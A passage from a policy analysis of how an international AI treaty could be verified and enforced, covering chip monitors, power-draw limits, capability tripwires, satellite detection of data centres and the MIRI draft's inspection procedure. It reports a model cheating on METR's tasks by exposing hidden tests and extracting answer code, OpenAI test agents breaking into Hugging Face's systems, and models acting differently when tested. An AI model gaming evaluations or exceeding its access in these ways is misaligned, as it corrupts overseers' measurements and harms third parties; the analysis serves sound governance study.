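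His false-alarm figure needs some care because the chip ran inference for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours of declared work. It was idle the rest of the time, including when the one alarm came. Half an hour of inference without an alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to six false alarms an hour.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which includes much more than training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work (the stage at which a model reads a prompt) out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. A cloud company with thousands of customers could easily make such an omission by mistake. The opposite error is more dangerous. An owner who secretly trains a model during the recordings can cause the monitor to treat training as declared work, and it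 will then raise no alarm at hidden training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors can investigate but which does not in itself show a violation.

Inspectors could check a developer's declaration by rerunning part of the declared computation. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which chips would keep logs and inspectors would compare them with the training the developer had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking the records from the network instead. Taps on the cables would save random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. Inspectors would then rerun small pieces of the declared computation and see whether they got the same results.

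A tap closer to the chip reveals more but is harder to install. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the connections of individual chips. Taps between servers are easier to install but give a less complete picture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting the tap at the edge of the data centre. A gateway would give every piece of traffic a time stamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner would later have to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. So far this is only a schematic design.

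Re-running work would also make power readings more informative. It is tempting to estimate the amount of computing from a site's electricity use, since every operation consumes energy. The same team of Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), starting from the relation

power = operations per second × energy per operation + overhead.

An outside meter measures only total energy use. The owner controls the energy per operation, which depends on factors such as the number format and the data, and partly controls the overhead. Suppose an honest owner might use between 100 and 150 units of energy on a declared job. A dishonest owner who uses only 100 on that job can use another 50 for hidden work without exceeding the total that inspectors have to allow.

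On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case calculation leaves room for hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule constructed from measurements hid at least 41 per cent. With all the additional restrictions considered in place, including the right to re-run declared work, the worst case fell to 5.9 per cent. An intelligence agency that knows a foreign site's electricity use but cannot re-run anything faces a worst case much closer to 116 per cent, so it can say very little about whether a particular run passed 10^24 FLOP.

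### What is ready and what is not

Governments could already send inspectors, install cameras and switch chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime with inspectors permanently on site would be enough to prevent violations at declared facilities. If the inspectors were still unsure what the chips were doing, they could cut the power to the whole site. This is crude but needs no new technology, though the owner's government would have to let the inspectors reach the switch.

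Power meters and current probes are also available, but nobody has shown that they work at a large site whose owner is trying to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2025 that partial re-running and chips that could guarantee how they are used were not yet ready. But it expects re-running, and inspectors with access to the code, to remain useful if AI methods change, because neither depends on a particular physical signature.

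Rahman and Tajdari call for three features that on-chip monitoring lacks: a way to read the chip's measurements that the owner cannot alter, a signed channel for sending them to the inspectors, and a secure start-up process that prevents the owner from replacing the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that tamper-resistant monitoring of this kind did not yet exist.

States outside a treaty would have no reason to install any of it. Other governments would have to judge those states' activity by either what spies can learn or the size of the building.

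### How quickly an inference site could start training

Size is a poor guide because a lawful inference site could start training very quickly. Reinforcement learning already makes chips alternate between inference and training. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, restarting the inference software and loading the updated parameters took about ten seconds per step for the smaller model and five for the larger one. Switching from training to inference therefore takes seconds when the software is ready and the cluster is small. Preparing thousands of chips for a training run they have never done would take longer, since engineers would have to load the data, test the links and deal with faulty machines. How much longer is largely guesswork, and the owner could do much of this work in advance with no change visible from outside.

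The main physical obstacle is the internal network, because a site built only for inference may have slower links between its servers than large-scale training normally needs. Inspectors could keep those links slow with the speed limits that the MIRI draft would allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such limits are harder to fake than other high-level chip measures and could probably be provided with existing technology, but it also lists numerous drawbacks. Even so, rewiring a hall full of servers would take longer and be more likely to attract attention than changing only the software.

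If a coalition without inspectors treated the ability to switch to forbidden training as grounds for a strike, every site with enough chips would qualify, whatever it was doing. On the assumptions used earlier for cluster limits, about 390 H100s would be enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A company that used its chips only to answer customers' queries would be as exposed to a strike as one that was secretly training a model. In the earlier formula, p would equal q, so the threat would give nobody a reason to comply.

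The coalition could limit the trigger to states it distrusts, but hospitals, banks and software companies in those states would still run models at sites large enough to qualify. Complying with the training ban would not protect them from attack. Computing capacity is a better reason to demand an inspection than to launch a strike, because inspectors can separate the lawful sites from the others.

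The start of a forbidden run would be a much fairer trigger for a strike, if anyone could observe it in time. Kimpson's monitor took seconds to raise an alarm, and the simulated site meter took a few minutes when the run was undisguised. A run on 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors in the building could check the alarm and cut the power in that time, but a government would almost certainly need longer to confirm the alarm, warn the owner and send aircraft.

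### When running the model is the danger

All these methods assume that the dangerous activity is training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "focuses on preventing training". They add that a model able to automate much of AI development would also require controls on inference, because it could find more efficient algorithms that offset the limits on hardware.

Hendrycks's example of a trigger, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, is largely an inference workload. The AIs would read and write code and interpret results, all by generating tokens. Some of their experiments would involve training, but many of those could be small enough to stay below any limit.

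Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. The figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, but they show how quickly the share can change. A rival government could not have seen this change from outside. It is also unclear what share would count as an intelligence recursion, and the chips would behave in much the same way whether the models led 26 per cent of the work or 90 per cent.

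A current probe would not help, since a chip that writes code for a paying customer does the same kind of work as one that writes code for the next Claude. Kimpson's monitor would presumably accept both as declared inference. Rahman and Tajdari count it as an advantage that their monitor does not read the content, because this protects trade secrets and users' privacy. But if AI research is the forbidden activity, inspectors would have to read prompts and outputs, or re-run samples of them, and most of what they read would belong to ordinary customers.

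Limiting the quantity of inference would avoid this intrusion. Aguirre's cap on how fast a system may run is one example, but it applies to each system separately, so every agent in a large fleet could stay far below it. A cap on a company's total inference would cover the fleet, but also every popular chatbot. The alternative is to forbid inference for particular purposes, but then the evidence would have to come from documents, intercepted messages and witnesses instead of the chips.

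### Who else depends on the building

Attacks on large data centres affected civilians in two campaigns in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre in Bahrain. According to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* (2026), the strikes left millions of residents of Dubai and Abu Dhabi without the phone apps they used for taxis, meals and banking.

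Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the attack and said they had wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If this translated statement is meant literally, they attacked before they knew what the centres were doing. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that Iran also argued that civilian-owned facilities were legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power", a description that could fit almost any large cloud company in a country at war.

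In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The stated reason was retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that people across Russia had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. Ukraine then hit another data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

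AI training was not the stated reason for any of these attacks, and Martin's mid-October article mentions no data centre attacked for that reason. But the Yandex strikes come close to what such an attack would look like. Two of the three sites combined ordinary cloud services with AI work, and the three together housed the company's supercomputers, which use A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Martin expects the loss to set back Russian AI. If Ukraine had correctly identified a forbidden training run and attacked to stop it, Russians would have lost the same emails and payments.

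The damage may also last longer for the customers than for the developer. In September, six months after the attack, AWS concluded that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had recovered by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A developer who expects an attack can protect a training run by regularly saving copies of the partly trained model elsewhere. The customers who share the building have no reason to expect an attack, and some will have kept the only copy of their data there.

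## Using capability tests as the trigger

People who want a threat of force fear what an AI model could do, which limits on compute and hardware only approximate. A trigger based on capability would avoid some of the problems with those limits. It would not need a schedule for lowering the compute threshold over time, because a model that could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen would set it off however little compute its developer had used. A medical model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would need no exemption if it could do nothing dangerous. The trigger would also cover an old model that became dangerous by reasoning for longer, which a limit on training misses.

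Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but a model's abilities can't be predicted before training. The MIRI draft agreement defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but inspectors cannot test for that ability.

### The abilities that might count

Most of the early capability thresholds came from AI companies, which began publishing them in 2023 to decide when their own models needed stronger protection. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discusses how to choose such thresholds, which Karnofsky calls tripwires. Under his scheme, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky disclosed that he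 is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

Karnofsky thought the companies' 2024 wording left too much room for interpretation. Google's threshold for biological weapons referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Two testers could run the same experiment and disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold. He therefore paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.

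OpenAI's current threshold for cyberattack is more specific. It is the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the wording, which the table paraphrases alongside Karnofsky's proposals.

| Ability | Threshold | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Karnofsky: does all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or by any means makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 | Realistic research tasks; signs of faster progress |
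| Cyberattack | OpenAI: without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems; or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets, given only a general goal | Benchmarks; expert trials on real software |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Karnofsky: advises a college-educated novice as well as an expert could, giving the novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
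| Escape from human control | Karnofsky: planning, coordination and evasion of oversight (a possible addition to his six tripwires) | Long, complex engineering projects, as partial evidence |

In 2024, a group of international scientists suggested a simpler version of the line for automated research, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance (recounted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Testers cannot tell from the model alone whether a company has crossed this line, because that depends partly on whether its staff approve the work.

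Karnofsky did not write his tripwires to justify an attack. One of them is a model that makes professional persuasion much cheaper, and he thinks the best response in some cases may be to let everyone use it. He says the danger behind his two cyber tripwires plausibly warrants heavy spending on safeguards, but that further analysis could change this. A model that does well on even the hardest test may still be unable to do the same damage in the real world, but he argues that its developer should assume a strong possibility that it can. A company can sensibly use that rule to decide whether to improve its security, but a government should not use it to decide whether to bomb a data centre.

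### A model that crossed the line in public

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

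OpenAI had delayed parts of the work while it strengthened its safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Separately, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer because agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

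If a rival state had announced that it would strike over this level of ability, the launch of a commercial product would have been grounds for war. The rival would at least have known that OpenAI had reached that level, because OpenAI said so. But OpenAI could be candid because the consequences were mild. If a "Critical" result might lead to a military strike, a developer would have good reason to hide the result or avoid running the test.

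The rival would also have had to choose between two dates. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule the ability out, which was a reason for caution but not proof that Astra had it. OpenAI made a firmer finding 25 days later, based on an overall judgement rather than a fixed passing score. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. In the evidence OpenAI published, experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws in each into working attacks. OpenAI may well have had more evidence, but a foreign government would have had to trust OpenAI's account of it.

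The rival could not have settled the question by opening an account either. OpenAI's published benchmark results came from a version with special access for security work. In the company's own jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden cyber requests, so a foreign tester using the public version would mostly be measuring the safeguards.

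### Three scores for one model

Two months earlier, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had tried to measure Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

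METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capability depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

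| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a state had announced it would attack over any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a full working week. OpenAI would have stayed within that limit under METR's usual rule but exceeded it under the other two, although the interval for the middle estimate runs from well below 40 hours to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

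The usual rule seems right for measuring engineering skill, since the model did not do the work. But a government worried about AI that breaks into computers could reasonably argue that extracting hidden source code is the ability it fears. Even then, 270 hours would be the wrong measure of that ability, because the figure partly reflects how easy the test software was to exploit.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a hostile government would have little reason to accept it, because OpenAI, the company under suspicion, supplied some of the evidence.

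### How much of the research is automated

The trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja defend is an intelligence recursion, which requires fully autonomous AI research. Anthropic put the share of research that Claude led in August 2026 at 26 per cent, far below that level. It is harder to say what a rival should conclude when the share is 60 or 80 per cent.

Karnofsky's tripwire has two parts, the share of the work that AI can do and the speed of progress, and they need not rise together. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude worked instantly. AI would have to do 50 per cent of the work to double the speed, and 90 per cent to increase it tenfold. This is a rough guide, since researchers freed from one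 task can start another, and AI can also try ideas that nobody had time for. Limited computing power could also slow research, because experiments take time to run whoever designs them.

A rival relying on the share of work alone might therefore attack a company whose research was hardly speeding up. Speed is closer to what governments fear, but developers can only measure it over months, and they have to separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and chips. Foreign analysts could not have checked Anthropic's figure without the company's internal records. At most, they could have looked for a change in how often it released better models.

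### Testing a model that already exists

A test of a finished model comes too late to prevent its training. By August, OpenAI had a version of Astra it could test, and a strike on the company's data centres after the announcement might have left copies intact elsewhere.

Inspectors could test checkpoints during training. The MIRI draft allows this for approved runs, and the treaty's technical agency can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrisome abilities or behaviour. The developer's staff and the inspectors see the same results and can stop the run within hours. But a checkpoint that has the forbidden ability is a dangerous model, and anyone who copies it can keep it after the run stops.

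A state could instead set its trigger at a lower level of ability, as an early warning. If the ability doubles every D months and the state needs T months to test, confirm and decide, then

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(T ÷ D).

If capability doubles every four months and a state needs four months to act, the trigger would have to be half the dangerous level. Measurements are not precise enough for such a margin. Under METR's usual rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours. That is a factor of eight, or three doublings, which would take a year at the assumed pace. To be sure of acting in time, a state would have to set its trigger so low that it would cover models companies already sell.

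### What a tester needs from the developer

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, along with a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. It also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning, and supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for the text it published. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

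Here an American company was cooperating with an outside tester it had chosen. A hostile state would almost certainly refuse its rival the same access, and the refusal would be weak evidence of guilt, because unrestricted testing for cyberattack would give the rival the use of a weapon and a close look at the country's best technology. Neutral testers might be acceptable, but both sides would have to trust them with the model.

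Spies could steal the test results instead. This is plausible, since Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI companies in 2025 as remarkably lax. But a stolen report would still need interpreting. An agent who obtained only the 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would give a very different warning from one who obtained only the 11-hour figure. MIRI sees a similar problem with intelligence on what foreign developers think of their own models, because the developers' opinions may be wrong or hard to interpret from a distance.

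### Scores that depend on the tester

A capability test measures what the testers managed to get a model to do, which depends partly on their instructions, their software and how long they let it run. Scher and colleagues think someone may discover a prompting method that makes an old model do much better on a critical test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

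A capability test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A state that complied with a capability limit could therefore never fully prove it, since its accuser could always say that a more determined tester would have found the ability. A state could also hide an ability by running only weak tests and truthfully reporting the low scores.

A developer's model might also pass the old version of a test and fail the new one. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, that it had updated some of its evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), and it added Astra's results on the new versions. This is good practice for a company, but a threat of force tied to test results would have to specify which version counted.

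Testers are also running out of hard questions. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test cannot measure how much further its ability extends. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the flaws during training, inflating its score, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

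METR's tasks have a similar limit. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under METR's usual rule. If METR leaves out the cheating attempts, the ratio rises to nearly 900, because leaving them out removes all the data from several of its most informative long tasks.

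Harder tests take longer, and Karnofsky notes that some AI research tasks may be hard to judge unless they run for months on a large computing budget. His test for biological weapons would require researchers to recruit novices, give them laboratory work and compare them with a group that had no AI help. Cyber tests can also cause damage, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers can train models on a published test, so good testers keep the questions secret. The threatened state then cannot find out in advance whether its model would pass.

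### Where the tests remain useful

Most of these problems are manageable if the tests are used to adjust a compute limit. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical agency may test models that members have declared and trained within the limits. Its own officials would run the tests, at its facilities or at monitored clusters, and could give member states a summary. No state would gain access to another's model without the owner's permission. The agency would use the results to decide whether to revise the limits on training, cluster size and research.

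Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP did as well on dangerous tasks as earlier models trained with 5 × 10^24. The agency could check this by testing more models and changing the prompts. If the result held up, it could propose a lower limit for future runs. If the agency was wrong, some developers would lose useful work until it corrected the limit. Late results also matter less for this purpose, because the agency would be looking for a trend across many models below the level at which the drafters expect danger.

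Scher and colleagues also suggest examining the training data, since a dataset designed to teach a model to automate AI research may reveal its purpose before any test does. This works only for declared runs. The article gives the agency no express power to test models that predate the treaty, which would include the most capable ones. The agency could download those with public parameters, but to test the others it would need their owners' cooperation. Since better prompting can make an old model more dangerous, the drafters should extend the article to cover these models.

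For states outside the treaty, information about capability can support other evidence. It can't justify force by itself, because the draft permits force only on credible evidence of a forbidden activity, and a high test score is not an activity. Suppose a coalition already had good evidence that a state was training far above the limit. If a reliable report showed that the state's previous model could do most of an AI company's research, the new run would be more alarming and sanctions would have less time to work. Without evidence of a run, the same report would justify demanding an inspection and searching more closely for the site. The coalition still would not know which building to strike, since the model could be running in any data centre with enough chips.

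## What outsiders can see, and what must be shown before force is used

A coalition has to find a training site before it can strike it. A large site needs a large power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling equipment because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Both leave traces outside the building, though smaller sites leave fainter ones.

### How small a site outsiders can find

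Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

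| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers (the whole site fits in a 12-metre container) | Ordinary commercial buildings |

Electricity records are another clue, because busy AI chips draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which can draw 500 megawatts. The electricity company would also have to share its records, and a hostile state can forbid that. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Sensors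 that pick up vibration from fans and compressors could help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby.

The figure of 10,000 comes mostly from one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that uses satellite images to tell data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it missed every site below 10 megawatts, so these four must have been the only small ones he tried. Four sites are far too few to fix a limit, and because none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier's true limit could lie anywhere in that range.

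Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single piece of open research, which does not establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the research suggests, and a state that tries to hide a site may be able to conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In a similar guess for the MIRI draft agreement, Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

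Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how outsiders can identify AI data centres without spying. Epoch's analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After the press reported new Amazon sites in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images of the county, found newly cleared land, and matched the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

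Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting the fans on its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five. But it once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

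Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 45 per cent of global AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts chips and the second measures their combined speed. The sites Epoch AI does not cover are not necessarily hidden, because it concentrates on large, recent sites, most of them American.

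But its success depends on openness. The analysts often learn where to look from news reports and building permits, which a closed country need not publish. In China, substations are often inside buildings, which makes one of the three clues harder to see. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so a site with more than 10,000 chips can lack the most useful clue even when nobody is trying to hide the site.

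Investigators can also examine who owns AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates this from manufacturers' sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Of the 4.5 million chips that it has not traced to a named major owner, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. These figures help investigators estimate how large a hidden cluster could be, but they don't show where the chips are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the chips they use. The estimates also leave out smuggled chips, which are among the most likely to end up in an undeclared site.

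### From a building to a violation

Suppose analysts find a site that has run about 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At half the chips' rated 8-bit speed, it could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the maximum lies between 1.8 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The minimum amount of training is zero, because the chips may have been used all month to answer customers' questions.

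A thermal satellite image could show that a site is running, but no satellite measures the total FLOP used there. In December 2025, the company SatVu published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which it claims shows the site's cooling systems and substations working in near real time (SatVu, 2025).

Outside observation can therefore sometimes clear a state, but it cannot show a violation. It clears the state if the site is too small or too new to have reached the limit. Based on the earlier run times, a site of 10,000 chips could be cleared this way for only about its first day under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but for about four months under a limit of 10^26.

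The more serious gap is below the detection limit. A single site just small enough to escape notice could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for a state outside the treaty to exceed any training limit below that figure.

Evidence of a forbidden total would have to come from inside, through an engineer who talks, a stolen log or an intercepted message. To encourage informants, the MIRI draft promises them and their families asylum and safe travel. This may be its most useful provision for dealing with outsiders, but small sites have fewer employees who could come forward. An informant's account also needs checking, which the treaty does by inspection.

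### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Articles X to XII of the MIRI draft set out the path from a suspicion to an attack. For a suspected member state, the full sequence is:

1. Another member notifies the suspected state, the head of the treaty's technical agency and the Executive Council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the concerned member can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The Council, initially the United States and China, must agree by consensus.
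3. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attack.

Any member can act before the fourth step. Article XII allows it to take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence or is about to. The attacker must publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The draft does not define credible evidence, so one government could act on a satellite image and an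 anonymous report while another demanded a copy of the training logs.

The drafters adapted the exchange of letters from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They chose five because AI moves faster, and they admit that even five may be too long. With a day for access, the process takes six days plus the Council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. In six days 10,000 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. Even if another member raised the alarm the moment a run began, inspectors would arrive before it passed the limit only if the cluster had fewer than about 1,900 H100s. Outsiders cannot reliably find clusters that small.

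A member can save time by requesting an inspection immediately, since Article X does not require the exchange of letters first. The delay is then one day plus the time the Council takes to deliberate, and by then 10,000 chips would already be close to the limit.

Whether this is fast enough depends on the safety margin. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have been tolerable in 2025, when models of that size were already public, but the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, six days would be enough to stop runs on clusters of up to about 190,000 H100s, most of which outsiders could probably find. The drafters' timetable would work better with that limit than with the lower one they chose.

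Searching vehicles would also achieve less than it does at a chemical plant, because the operator can send the finished model out over a network during the 24 hours before the inspectors enter. When the Council calls the inspection, it could order the site to disconnect from outside networks immediately, but someone would still have to check that the operator had obeyed.

### What an accused great power can block

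If the suspected site is in China, the inspection needs China's consent, which China can refuse without giving a reason. A formal finding of violation presumably needs China's consent too, because the Council makes all its "proactive" decisions by consensus.

China can veto an inspection but not an American attack, because Article XII lets each member decide on its own to use force. A veto can therefore stop the inspection that might have cleared China, leaving the United States to decide whether to attack using the evidence it already has. If the Council needs consensus to find that a strike was unnecessary or badly aimed, an attacker with a seat on the Council could also veto that finding.

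This matters less at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors can already be present. For undeclared ones, the drafters could borrow another rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, an inspection would go ahead unless both members objected. Neither power would accept this easily, since it would let the other send inspectors to almost any building it named. The draft does offer some protection against abuse, because a member has to accept no more than 20 challenge inspections a year and the inspectors need its approval.

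### What the presumption of intent leaves to prove

Under Article II of the MIRI draft, unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove that aim. The accuser still has to show that a training run exists, how large it is, and that nobody authorised it. Authorisation is easy to check because the treaty's agency keeps the records, but outsiders cannot measure the run's size.

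The presumption helps even less when a coalition wants to act early. To stop a run before it passes 10^24 FLOP, the coalition has to show that the state "imminently intends" to exceed the limit. It no longer has to prove that the state wants to build superintelligence, but it does have to prove that the state plans to keep the chips running for, say, another 20 hours, and satellites can't reveal that intention any better.

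The draft also gives states no way to rebut the presumption. A state that trained a large weather model could open its data and code to inspectors and show that the model only made forecasts. It would still be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, although a sensible coalition would not bomb it. The draft could make the presumption rebuttable and specify what a state must provide to rebut it, such as access to the code, the data and the finished model. An accused government would then have a reason to cooperate after a breach, which the current text does not give it.

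### A refused inspection as the trigger

A coalition could tie its threat to how the suspected state responds to an inspection request, rather than to total compute. This procedural trigger would have three parts: outsiders identify an undeclared cluster above a stated size, the coalition names the site and requests an inspection, and the state refuses or lets a published deadline pass.

The coalition could know all three facts without measuring any computation, and the accused state would know them too. The state could not break the rule by accident, as it might if its engineers counted FLOP differently from the coalition's, and it could return to compliance at any time by opening the site. In the earlier formula, this lowers q, the chance that a compliant state is attacked, because a state that has done nothing forbidden can show that.

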